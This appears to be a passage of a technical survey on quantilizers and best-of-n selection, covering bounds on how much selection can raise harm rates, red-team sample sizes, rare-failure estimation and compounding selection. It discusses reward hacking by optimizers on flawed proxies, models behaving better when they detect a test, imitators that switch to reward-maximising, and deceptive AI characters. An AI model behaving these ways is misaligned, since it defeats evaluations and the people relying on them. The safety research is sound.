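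Another method avoids estimating a threshold by drawing N outputs and returning one of the top m at random. Each draw has at most a 1/m chance of being returned, so no output's probability can rise more than N/m-fold. For example, returning one of the top 10 from 100 draws has a worst-case factor of 10.

Best-of-10 is the version of this method that uses the fewest draws, with N = 10 and m = 1. Larger batches with N/m = 10 keep the same factor and raise the average percentile. *OrderGrad* gives j/(k + 1) as the average percentile of the jth-lowest of k draws. By this formula, a random pick from the top 2 of 20 draws averages 0.929, and one from the top 10 of 100 averages 0.946. With 1,000 draws the average is 0.9496, so the last 900 draws add very little. Best-of-n is already a good approximation to a quantilizer for many purposes, and a developer can get most of the remaining advantage with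 ten times the computation.

A small q requires many draws under either method. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay about applying Taylor's rule to systems like language models, measures selection in bits, with each bit halving q. Ten bits take about a thousand draws and twenty bits about a million. The essay argues that a developer would probably gain more capability by training a larger model for longer. It also finds little net safety benefit, since whatever makes the quantilizer more powerful than its base model also moves it further from outputs that people have reason to trust.

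One reader replied there that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that optimize freely, in cases where the base distribution is safe and the task needs only mild selection, and were never meant to make generative models safer. The same reader suggested training a second model on the selected outputs to avoid the computation needed for repeated sampling, though the cap on density ratios would then hold only to the extent that the second model reproduced the selected distribution.

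For tasks where 1/q draws would be far too many, a weaker guarantee might be practical. Taylor's theorem protects against every cost function, but a developer could instead protect only against those that a neural network can learn to recognize, by training the agent against an opponent. The opponent bets on whether an output came from the agent or from the base distribution, at odds set by q, and the agent learns to earn proxy reward without letting the opponent profit. Training the opponent requires outputs from both sources but no examples of real harm. This resembles existing methods of learning from demonstrations, so it is practical to try.

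### When the guarantee extends to true reward

A limit on hidden cost limits how bad the average true reward can be only under further assumptions, which Carey worked out. Carey splits the true reward into the proxy reward and an implicit reward, which is everything the proxy leaves out, whether good or bad. The analysis assumes that the base distribution is adequate, meaning its average implicit reward is at least −k for some known k. The reasoning is that a teacher who leaves a requirement out of the instructions will usually still respect it when demonstrating the task.

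The quantilizer has the best guarantee when the implicit reward can never exceed some limit c. In that case

average true reward ≥ average proxy reward − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

When c = 0, an output may be worse than its proxy reward indicates but never better, and the formula reduces to Taylor's result. In an invented example, c = 0, k = 0.5 and the proxy reward is spread evenly from 0 to 100.

| q | Average proxy reward | Guaranteed average true reward |
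|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.005 | 99.75 | −0.25 |

The best choice here is q = 0.1. Selecting the top 1% instead loses the entire gain over imitation. If k were 50, imitation would have the best guarantee. The right q therefore depends on k, and *Embedded Agency* asks how anyone would estimate a quantity like k. It describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until a possibly sudden failure. In the table, the proxy column likewise keeps rising after the guarantee has started to fall.

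A positive c weakens the guarantee quickly. At q = 0.1, each unit of c lowers it by 9. This happens because hidden gains can offset hidden losses in the base average. Suppose half the outputs are better than their proxy reward by 100 and the other half are worse by 100. The average implicit reward is zero, yet a 0.5-quantilizer might return only the worse half. MIRI similarly says that Taylor's rule behaves poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

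When the implicit reward has a lower limit but no upper one, either imitation or plain optimization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. No output can be worse than its proxy reward by more than the limit, so choosing the highest proxy reward gives an optimizer its best guarantee. A quantilizer gets less proxy reward than the optimizer, but its worst possible loss is just as large. The base average might be high only because of one output with an enormous implicit reward, which imitation would keep but the quantilizer discards.

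If the implicit reward is unbounded above and below, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. The discarded outputs might have arbitrarily large gains that offset equally large losses among the remaining ones, so even a slight departure from the base probabilities could leave a loss of any size.

Taylor's theorem requires only that the average hidden cost under the base distribution be low, so a single output can be arbitrarily costly if it is rare enough. This is a weaker requirement than the one a reader proposed in the discussion of *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, which limits the hidden cost of each output. The essay's author doubted that useful bounds on the cost exist, and that doubt applies to the average as well.

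Carey also proves that some common compromises between imitation and optimization have no guarantee. If a strategy can take an action that the demonstrations never include, its hidden loss can be arbitrarily large. When actions are continuous, the same is true of an agent that picks the single action with the highest weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to the demonstrations, because any single action then has a base probability of zero.

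### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed proxy reward. For each task, Carey ranked recordings of human play by proxy reward, kept a top fraction ranging from one half to one hundredth, and trained a neural network to imitate those recordings. Carey compared the resulting networks with a network that imitated all the recordings and a reinforcement-learning agent that maximized the proxy reward.

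| Task | Recordings | Proxy reward | True reward | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

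In all three tasks, the optimizer earned a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers beat it on true reward. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also substantially outperformed imitation, while those with larger q gained little over it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

The results don't match the theory. Video Pinball was the only task with a guarantee, because its implicit reward alone had an upper limit, as trapping the ball could only lower the true reward. Yet quantilization did best on Hopper, which had no guarantee. One possible explanation is that, in the recordings, people who made the hopper lean further forward also tended to perform better.

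Carey's experiments are a limited test of the theorems, because the guarantee concerns the exact top fraction of a known distribution, whereas the networks learned an approximation from a finite set of recordings. At q = 0.01, the top fraction contains about 38 recordings in Hopper and only about four in Video Pinball. The proxy reward rose as q fell in Mountain Car and Hopper but followed no clear trend in Video Pinball, so the quantilizers there may not have selected for proxy reward as intended. The results support the case against optimizing these proxies outright, but the case for quantilization over imitation rests on one setting in one task, with five training runs.

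### When the top fraction is itself bad

A quantilizer can satisfy Taylor's theorem and still return mostly bad outputs. This can happen when q is too low. If many outputs combine a good score with a low hidden cost, but the few highest-scoring ones all have a high hidden cost, a small q selects only those few, as happens in the three-output example at q = 0.01. If q is too high, the selection is full of mediocre outputs, as at q = 0.5. If every high-scoring output has a high hidden cost, no value of q helps.

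Such failures, however, require harmful outputs to be fairly common in the base distribution. For the whole top fraction to be harmful, the harm rate p must be at least q, and for most of it to be harmful, p must exceed q/2. A 0.01-quantilizer can't return mostly harmful outputs if fewer than one base draw in 200 is harmful, no matter how bad the reward model is. The objection is therefore strongest where p is unknown or where the task calls for a very small q. When every high-scoring output is harmful, the problem is the proxy reward, and any rule that relies on its ranking will perform poorly.

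In some cases, it may help to choose among all outputs that score close to the maximum, however many there are, instead of among a fixed fraction. This rule would be less likely to return mediocre outputs, but more likely to leave only harmful ones to choose from. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyzes an agent of this type. It explores until it has visited every state of its environment, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there.

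Some states are corrupt, meaning their observed reward is wrong. With rewards between 0 and 1, the threshold is 1 minus the square root of the fraction of states that are corrupt, or 0.9 if one state in a hundred is corrupt. The agent's average shortfall from the best achievable true reward provably approaches zero as that fraction shrinks. This guarantee applies to average quality and depends on there being many more genuinely good states than corrupt ones.

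A designer can sometimes choose a task with many similar, safe ways to reach the maximum score. One example is building a single paperclip, with no credit for a second, when suitable wire and tools are within reach. A random choice among the top-scoring methods is then probably safe. This argument relies on people judging correctly that a safe method exists, which is easier for a paperclip than for a cure for cancer.

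### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with few bits of choice?

Another objection is that quantilization adds nothing new, because a q-quantilizer performs about as well as an ordinary optimizer that has to specify its plan in log₂(1/q) bits. For q = 1/1,024, that is ten bits. Researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and had generally found the idea unsatisfactory. If quantilization is equivalent to such a restriction, it should be unsatisfactory too.

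The equivalence has an argument in each direction. First, a fixed pseudo-random program can reproduce a numbered list of random draws from the base distribution. An output from the top 1/1,024 will probably appear within the first few thousand entries, so an optimizer can specify one by its number, using about ten bits plus a small constant. The optimizer can therefore do at least as well as the quantilizer.

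Conversely, suppose the base distribution favors plans with short descriptions. The best ten-bit plan then has probability 1/1,024, again up to a constant factor, so a quantilizer with q slightly below that probability will do at least as well as that plan.

Both arguments compare the proxy reward the two systems achieve, but not the hidden harms that quantilizers were proposed to limit. An optimizer that picks the best of 1,024 draws from a careful base distribution is best-of-1,024, so it can multiply the base distribution's expected harm by at most 1,024. An optimizer that picks from 1,024 plans of unknown origin also makes a ten-bit choice, but every plan on its list could be catastrophic. The protection comes from the base distribution, and the number of bits determines only how much selection can weaken it.

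The constants also matter more for safety than for performance. Each additional bit doubles the worst-case factor, so a constant of ten bits, which is negligible under the equivalence, multiplies the limit on expected cost by about a thousand. The second argument is also weak because a distribution that favors short descriptions, unlike one based on what careful people do, may give a short but dangerous program a substantial probability.

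Limited optimization can still be useful when the proxy reward is wrong. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its formal model, that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximizing a proxy reward unless an astronomical amount of information went into specifying that reward. It then proves that a sufficiently constrained agent can do better with a proxy built from a modest amount of information than an agent with no information about the goal. In that proof, the agent's behavior is constrained to stay close to a baseline distribution, so the agent's performance, like a quantilizer's, depends on how good the baseline is.

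## What must be true of the base distribution

Bounds such as np only limit how much selection can raise a harm rate. To rely on one, a developer needs to know the harm rate before selection, for the prompt in question and the model that will generate the candidates.

### A low harm rate on each prompt

If a developer can tolerate a harmful reply with probability ε, best-of-n stays within that tolerance under any reward model as long as p, the probability that a single draw from the base model is harmful, is at most ε/n. For best-of-64 and a tolerance of one in a thousand, this limit is one in 64,000. When harms differ in severity, the expected harm of a single draw must likewise be at most the tolerated expected harm divided by n.

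The condition must hold for each prompt separately. Averaging over a fixed mix of prompts gives a weaker guarantee, that best-of-n raises the average harm rate at most n-fold. Suppose that average is one in 100,000. If every prompt has exactly that rate, best-of-64 returns a harmful output at most 0.064% of the time on each prompt. If instead one prompt in 10,000 has a rate of 10% and the rest have a rate of zero, the average is the same, but 64 draws on the bad prompt include a harmful output 99.9% of the time.

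Over all traffic, the second system is safer, with at most one harmful reply in 10,000, because a harm rate of 10% can't rise more than tenfold. This low average doesn't protect the people who send the bad prompt. It also holds only while the mix of prompts stays the same, and people who search for unusual prompts can push the harm rate far above it.

Ordinary rewording can do the same. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had Grok-3 reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to craft an attack, and estimated the harm rate of every version. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated harm rate was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. With best-of-64, the chance of returning a harmful response would stay below one in 100,000 for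 the original wording but could be close to 100% for the worst rewording.

The very low estimates are shaky because the researchers checked their method against direct counts from 10,000 outputs per request, far too few to confirm a rate of one in 8 million. The high estimates have better support, since harmful outputs appeared sooner when the researchers sampled normally from the rewordings with the highest estimates.

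### Counting harmless draws

If a developer draws m outputs for a prompt and none are harmful, the harm rate p may still be above zero, with a 95% upper limit of about 3/m. All m draws are harmless with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, or roughly e^(−pm), which falls to 5% when pm is about 3. Any rate above 3/m would therefore have produced at least one harmful output with probability at least 95%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AI safety tests. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 clean trials. Ruling out a rate of one in 64,000, as best-of-64 requires, takes about 3 × 64,000 = 192,000 clean draws, all on the same prompt. If one draw is harmful, the upper limit on the harm rate after m draws rises to about 4.7/m, and the developer needs about 304,000 draws in total, with no second harmful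 one.

The same 192,000 draws, grouped into 3,000 batches of 64, could test best-of-64 directly. A developer would then have to check only the 3,000 selected outputs, and if all were harmless, the upper limit on harm after selection would be 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. This limit would apply only to the reward model used in the test, so a developer who retrained it would have to repeat the test, whereas a limit on p covers every reward model.

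Both tests depend on recognizing harm. If a judge misses half of the harmful outputs, the upper limit doubles to 6/m. If it wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, it raises about 19 false alarms in 192,000 draws, and a person has to read each one. Finding no harmful outputs limits the probability of harm, but it limits average harm only if there is a cap on how much harm one output can do. Otherwise, a single unseen output could be harmful enough to dominate the average.

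Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should shift beliefs about the harm rate. Suppose the rate is either one in 64,000 or half that. A clean run of 192,000 draws is about 4.5 times as likely under the lower rate, which is useful evidence. A clean run of 520 draws, the number of prompts in the AdvBench safety benchmark, is only 1.004 times as likely, so it barely helps distinguish the two rates. By Kaur's formula, even 100,000 clean draws can't double the odds in favor of the halved rate once the higher rate is below about one in 72,000. Best-of-64 already requires a rate nearly that low.

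*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes the extreme case, where the sample is so small that the behavior's count is almost always zero, whether its true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

### Estimating a rare rate from fewer samples

Researchers have reduced the number of draws needed by making harmful outputs more common and correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues make the model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activations. They sample from the altered model and weight each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If 10% of the altered model's outputs are harmful, and each of those is a thousand times less likely under the original, the estimated harm rate is 0.01%. With 500 samples, the method can estimate rates of around one in 10,000.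 It requires the model's weights and, like direct counting, a reliable judge.

Best-of-64 requires a rate about six times lower than that. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate failure rates as low as about one in 100,000 using roughly 1,000 labeled outputs and a batch of unlabeled ones. They start from two versions of a model, one before and one after safety training, and measure how the training changed the probability of each next token. They then reverse that change and keep going past the original model until failures become common. Over part of this range, the logarithm of the failure rate follows nearly a straight line. The token probabilities of the failures sampled at one point give the line's slope there, so a single labeled batch is enough to extend the line back to the safety-trained model.

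In the main example, the model Qwen3-8B must write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time, and it fails if it writes a plain equality test. Two thousand outputs from the safety-trained model typically contain no failures. At the amplified setting, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed. In 37 of 41 test cases, the resulting estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count.

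One estimate was about eight times too low and another was five times too high. Reweighting the same samples, as Angell and colleagues do, was often more accurate but sometimes failed badly. In one task its estimate was 77 times too low, because the amplified model hardly ever wrote the programs that accounted for the real model's failures. With an error that large, a supposed limit of one in a thousand for best-of-64 would really be one in 13.

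The 3/m rule requires independent draws and a reliable judge, but no assumptions about how the model fails. The other methods need fewer draws, but they assume either that an altered model's failures resemble the original's or that a linear trend continues. So far, the evidence that their estimates remain accurate for failure rates near one in 100,000 comes from one small model writing short pieces of code.

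### Forecasting the worst prompts

An estimate for one prompt does not cover prompts that nobody has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small sample of prompts to forecast the harm rate of the worst prompt in a large deployment. For each sampled prompt, they measure the probability of the harmful behavior, which is usually above zero even if the behavior never appears in testing. They then fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it.

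The line is straight when the number of prompts and the negative logarithm of the highest harm rate are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies that negative logarithm by a constant factor less than 1, which is 0.75 in the invented example below. A test of 1,000 prompts would supply the first two rows, and the forecast would supply the other two.

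| How rare the prompt is | −ln p | Harm rate p | Limit for best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16 | 0.00000011 | 0.0007% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12 | 0.0000061 | 0.04% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 0.00012 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6.75 | 0.0012 | 7% |

Every prompt in the test would satisfy the condition for best-of-64, but the worst prompt in a deployment a hundred times larger would miss it by a factor of about 70.

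To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely two Claude models and their two base models were to reply with a particular harmful sentence. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

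One fixed sentence is a narrow measure of harm because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were correct 75% of the time about when the worst prompt's rate would exceed one half.

The method also assumes that the tested prompts are representative of later ones. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They say the highest scores may rise faster than the line, or a dangerous kind of prompt may be too rare to appear in the test but still appear in deployment.

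No forecasting method can fix that second problem if a model's behavior on common prompts reveals little about its behavior on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself so that its worst scores are easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecasts about 60-fold.

A company with its own traffic can measure average rates more directly. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took past conversations, deleted the old model's last reply and had the new model write another. Their predictions for the rates of 20 kinds of undesired behavior were off by a median factor of 1.5, though the largest errors were around tenfold. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) shows that outside researchers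 can use public conversations for the same purpose.

OpenAI's method can't measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Its rates are averages over traffic, so they support only the weaker guarantee about averages. Best-of-64 could raise an average rate of one in 200,000 to about one in 3,000.

If a model behaves better when it detects a test, even 192,000 test draws without a failure may come from a different distribution than the one its users sample. Replaying real conversations helps with this problem because they are harder to recognize as tests. GPT-5.2 classified nearly all the items in some conventional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of the replayed conversations, close to its rate of 5.4% for real traffic.

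### A model of people can differ from the people

Nobody can write down the probability of everything a careful human might do, so the practical substitute for a trusted base distribution is a language model trained on human text and prompted to answer as a good person would. Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that such a model also contains characters nobody would trust.

The prompt may lead the model to play someone who sincerely but wrongly believes they are good. Asking for exceptional ability adds risk, because the model might play a biologist whose beneficial invention also makes engineered pandemics more likely. A single draw probably gives an answer like an ordinary person's, but selecting from many draws can yield an answer from a biologist more capable than any now living, or from a deceptive AI posing as a kind and brilliant biologist.

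The limits on selection still hold for the model's own probabilities, but the people it imitates might never produce such outputs. Answers from an unusually persuasive character would also tend to rank near the top, where selection raises probabilities most. The strength of the argument depends on how often a model would play such characters, which Jermyn doesn't estimate.

A reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than free optimizers, not safer than their base distribution. This does not resolve Jermyn's worry about the base, and the same reader expected an unsafe training distribution to matter more than the safety lost through selection.

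Another reader proposed asking only for fairly good research and feeding the results back into training, so that the same request would produce better research over time. Jermyn did not find this very reassuring, because a continuous path might lead from an average human to a dangerous misaligned model.

### Staying close to an imitation

Cohen and colleagues explain why even an excellent imitation can leave this gap. A model that learns to predict a trusted agent is trained to minimize the KL divergence of the agent from the model, which is an average over what the agent does, so actions the agent never takes don't enter it. Suppose the agent never causes harm, while the model does so with probability 0.0001 and otherwise matches the agent's relative odds. The divergence is 0.0001 nats, which looks like near-perfect imitation, yet best-of-10,000 from this model could return a harmful output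 63% of the time.

In the other direction, the divergence of the model from the agent is infinite, because the model sometimes takes actions the agent never takes. So a policy can stay very close to a good imitation and still have infinite divergence from the agent.

Cohen and colleagues prove that more training data does little to close the gap for an idealized predictor, which considers every computer program that could have produced the agent's behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. A program that imitates the agent well can be given an extra instruction to start maximizing reward once a certain event first happens. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the new program starts with about a millionth of the original's weight.

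Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative weight. When it happens, the predictor still assigns the switch a probability on the order of one in a million. An agent under a KL limit can make the switch using about 14 nats and then maximize reward with almost no further KL divergence, even if the trusted agent would never behave that way. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

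Best-of-64 could raise the probability of such a switch to at most about 64 in a million. The theorem is still relevant to selection because it means p can be above zero in new situations even if the trusted agent's own rate is exactly zero.

The experiment in which agents playing a teacher learned to send empty messages gives this argument some practical support. If the 10-nat agents were as close to the conversations behind Mixtral's training data as they were to Mixtral, teachers would have to go silent in roughly one in 22,000 (e¹⁰) of those conversations. Cohen and colleagues find even that rate implausible, so they infer that the agents were further from the human data than from the model, though they couldn't measure the distance to the human data. When chats were longer but the total budget was the same, empty messages were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent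 with 20.

The evidence is limited because Mixtral is not the idealized predictor in the theorem. The argument also requires reward-maximizing behavior to be generally simple, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show this. They discarded one of their four 10-nat agents because it had learned to earn much less reward than the others.

Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the agent assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If a correct model of the agent is among the plausible ones, any action the agent never takes gets a probability of zero. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model, although combining several models might approximate it.

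### Useful outputs must be more common than harmful ones

A base distribution can be safe, well measured and faithful to the people it imitates, but still be of little use for a hard task. Jermyn observes that a single draw from a model of good people is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve a problem in quantum chemistry. Taking more draws makes both outcomes more likely.

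Suppose that one output in 10,000 solves a hard problem and one in 10,000 is harmful. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one solution, a developer needs about 30,000 draws, which also have a 95% chance of including a harmful output. To keep the limit on harm at one in a thousand with that many draws, the probability p that a draw is harmful must be no higher than one in 30 million. Harmful outputs would then have to be 3,000 times rarer than solutions, and confirming this by counting would take about 90 million draws with no harmful outputs.

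A reward model that reliably ranks solutions above harmful outputs would avoid this trade-off, but safety would then depend on the reward model instead of the base distribution. Alternatively, the developer could use a base model that solves the problem more often. If it succeeded once in ten draws, 30 draws would be enough, and p could be as high as one in 30,000. This helps only if harmful outputs don't become more common in the same proportion. The developer also has to measure p again, because the base distribution has changed.

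## Selection repeated over steps, episodes and training rounds

Developers can improve a base model by training it on its own selected outputs, or get better answers from the same model by selecting at every step instead of once at the end. In both cases, each selection builds on the previous one, so the single-choice limit np no longer applies to the final result.

### When risks add and when they multiply

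Suppose an agent makes T choices, each by best-of-n, and the base model's harm rate is at most p at every choice, whatever happened earlier. Each selected output is then harmful with probability at most np, so the chance that at least one is harmful is at most the sum of these probabilities, Tnp. For 1,000 choices by best-of-10, with p at one in ten million, the limit is 0.1%. The same bound applies when the choices are spread across separate conversations with different users.

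The harm rate must be that low even in situations the base model seldom reaches, because earlier selections can lead there. Suppose an agent opens an administrator account in one run out of 1,000 and, once inside, deletes the wrong files one time in 1,000. The base model does this damage once in a million runs. If a faulty reward model favors both actions, best-of-10 takes each with a probability just under 1%, so the damage happens about once in 10,000 runs. Each selection can raise the probability of an action at most tenfold, but the two increases multiply, which makes the damage about 99 times as likely.

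The probabilities of successive steps multiply, so their density ratios do too. If each step's ratio can reach n, the ratio for T steps can reach nᵀ.

When a program is written in ten segments, choosing the best of four complete programs generates as much text as choosing the best of four candidates for each segment in turn. The table compares the two methods for two hypothetical harms. In the first, a single harmful segment is enough, and each segment is harmful with probability 0.0001. In the second, ten innocent-looking segments leak data only in combination, and each takes the required form with probability 0.1.

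| | Single draw | Best-of-4 over whole programs | Best-of-4 at each segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio for a program | 1 | 4 | 4¹⁰, or about 1 million |
| Highest harm rate if one bad segment suffices | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Highest harm rate if all ten must combine | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 2.5 billion | 1 in 43,000 |

Selecting at each segment adds no risk when one bad segment is enough to cause harm, but it makes harm that requires several bad segments together more than 200,000 times as likely as in a single draw. This increase comes from its ability to assemble rare combinations of segments, which also lets it reach much higher proxy rewards.

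When MIRI announced Taylor's paper, it acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One way to see why is that the worst-case factors multiply across rounds. To keep the total factor at 10 over 100 rounds, a quantilizer can allow a factor of only about 1.023 per round, so it can discard only the lowest-scoring 2.3% of the base distribution each time. If each round's proxy reward is independent and normally distributed, this raises the average proxy reward by 0.055 standard deviations per round.

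Drawing from the top tenth of complete 100-round sequences has the same worst-case factor and gains about 0.18 standard deviations per round. But it requires trying out whole sequences before committing to one, which an agent acting in the real world can't do without a good simulator.

### Hidden costs that build up over time

The factor nᵀ covers harms that depend on the sequence in any way, but many harms have a simpler structure. Taylor analyzed a series of unrelated games whose hidden harms add up. In *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018), the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy treats a more general case in which each action affects what happens next.

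The setting is a finite Markov decision process, which has a limited number of states and actions and known probabilities of moving between states. Each state has a proxy reward and an unknown penalty that is never negative. A run's total penalty is the sum of the penalties of the states it passes through, with later steps counting for less. A state's penalty doesn't depend on which other states the run visits or in what order.

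Under this assumption, only the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state matters. Let η be an upper limit on the base policy's average penalty. In the worst case, the entire penalty falls on the state whose share has grown the most. If that share has grown r-fold, the average penalty can reach ηr. Kosoy's policy therefore maximizes

average proxy reward − η × (largest ratio of time shares)

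This bound has the same form as Carey's guarantee for a single choice, which limited the hidden loss to at most k/q. Suppose a delivery robot's base policy spends 2% of its time on a staircase and a new policy spends 10% there, and no other state's share of time grows by a larger factor. Hidden costs can then rise at most fivefold, however many moves the robot makes. No policy could raise the cost of the staircase more than 50-fold, because a robot that spent all its time there would spend only 50 times as long there as under the base policy. By contrast, best-of-4 at each of 100 moves could make a particular route up to 4¹⁰⁰ times as likely.

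Kosoy shows that the best policy can be found exactly by solving a linear program, a standard optimization problem with efficient algorithms. Its variables are the shares of time the policy spends taking each action in each state. The constraints make these shares consistent with the transition probabilities and set them to zero in states the base policy never visits. The resulting policy depends only on the current state, but it may need to choose actions at random, which an ordinary reward maximizer never needs to do.

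The running time grows only polynomially with the number of states. But for a language model, the state is the text so far, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. The ten-segment program has the same problem on a smaller scale. It can penalize a harmful combination only if the state records every earlier segment, and the largest ratio can then be as high as nᵀ again. The method works best for physical or economic costs that accumulate in recognizable situations, and it requires a reliable model of how actions lead to those situations.

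### Step-by-step verifiers and backtracking

Selecting among unfinished texts requires scoring them, and a process verifier is a program that does this. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies how errors in these scores build up as a model writes.

If finished texts either pass or fail a test, the ideal score for a partial text is the probability that the base model will complete it into a text that passes. When a sampler picks each next token with probability proportional to its base probability times the score of the text with that token added, the finished texts follow exactly the same distribution as rejection sampling over whole texts.

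The density ratios still multiply, but each step's ratio is the new score divided by the previous one, so the intermediate scores cancel. This leaves the final score, which is 1, divided by the starting score, which is the acceptance rate a. The density ratio for the whole text is therefore 1/a, as for ordinary rejection sampling.

Step-by-step sampling can also take far fewer draws than rejection sampling over whole texts. If no step's ratio exceeds 2, the number of draws grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps H, while sampling whole texts might need 2ᴴ.

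Errors in the scores disrupt this cancellation. In one example, the base model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a text passes if it contains no *c*. The verifier is exact, except that it overrates partial texts ending in *a* by a small fraction. Every finished text still passes, but it tends to contain too many *a*'s.

With an error of 10%, about 52.4% of the letters are a's instead of 50%. Suppose a text of 10,000 letters is harmful if it has more than 5,200 a's. With exact scores, about one attempt in 33,000 would produce a harmful text, but with the faulty verifier, about 77% of attempts do. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance from the correct distribution grows at least in proportion to the error times √H, until the two distributions barely overlap.

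The errors don't grow in this way if each partial text's score is the average score of its possible continuations. There is no particular reason to expect this of a verifier fitted to examples of partial texts.

A verifier can also detect mistakes one step late. It then gives every candidate for the next token the same score, so the sampler reproduces the base distribution. The score shows whether the previous token was a mistake, but a sampler that only moves forward can't use that information.

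Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the sampler delete tokens. Their algorithm, VGB, takes a random walk through partial texts. At each step it stays where it is with probability one half, and otherwise adds a token or deletes the last one. The weight for adding a token is its base probability times the score of the longer text, and the weight for deletion is the score of the current text.

If the verifier overrates a partial text by 10%, the weights for entering that text and for leaving it by deletion both rise by 10%. The error cancels over a long walk, so the relative probability of each finished text depends only on its base probability and the final test.

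The guarantee requires that every partial score be within a fixed factor of the ideal score and that the sampler can run the final test exactly. The number of steps then grows with H² and with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the largest remaining error in the probability of any event. The harm rate is therefore at most p/a + δ. Cutting δ from one in a thousand to one in a million only about doubles the number of steps. The limit p/a holds for any filter, so the final test doesn't have to identify harm perfectly.

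A walk often ends on an unfinished text and has to start again, so the total computation grows with H³, where H is the answer's length in tokens. A modified walk reduces this to H², but H² is still a million for an answer of 1,000 tokens.

A trained verifier may be accurate only on average. For that case, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which the number of steps grows with H⁵. For most outputs that the ideal sampler would produce, VGB's probability is then not much lower than the ideal sampler's. This helps average quality, because best-of-n can pick a good output from several runs, but it doesn't limit harm, because it puts no upper limit on the probability of bad outputs. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that low mean squared error in the scores is not enough to give any efficient algorithm a useful guarantee.

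In experiments, VGB usually matched the intended distribution better than forward-only sampling. On the three-letter task with a trained verifier, its advantage grew as the text got longer. When a small Qwen model wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of test lengths from 92 to 70, while the variety of tests and types of data were about the same. To save time, the researchers stopped each walk at its first finished text. This shortcut can bias the results, and the theorem doesn't cover it. None of these tasks measured rare harms.

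### Training on selected outputs

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning makes the effect of selection permanent. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) describes a version in which a program checks each completion's final answer and the developer fine-tunes the model on the completions that pass. *WHALE* (2026) repeats the process, using each updated model to generate the next batch of completions.

If training exactly reproduced the distribution of accepted completions, the limit for rejection sampling would apply. For example, on a prompt where 5% of completions pass, no completion could become more than 20 times as likely. A second round with the same pass/fail test would then change nothing, because every completion would already pass.

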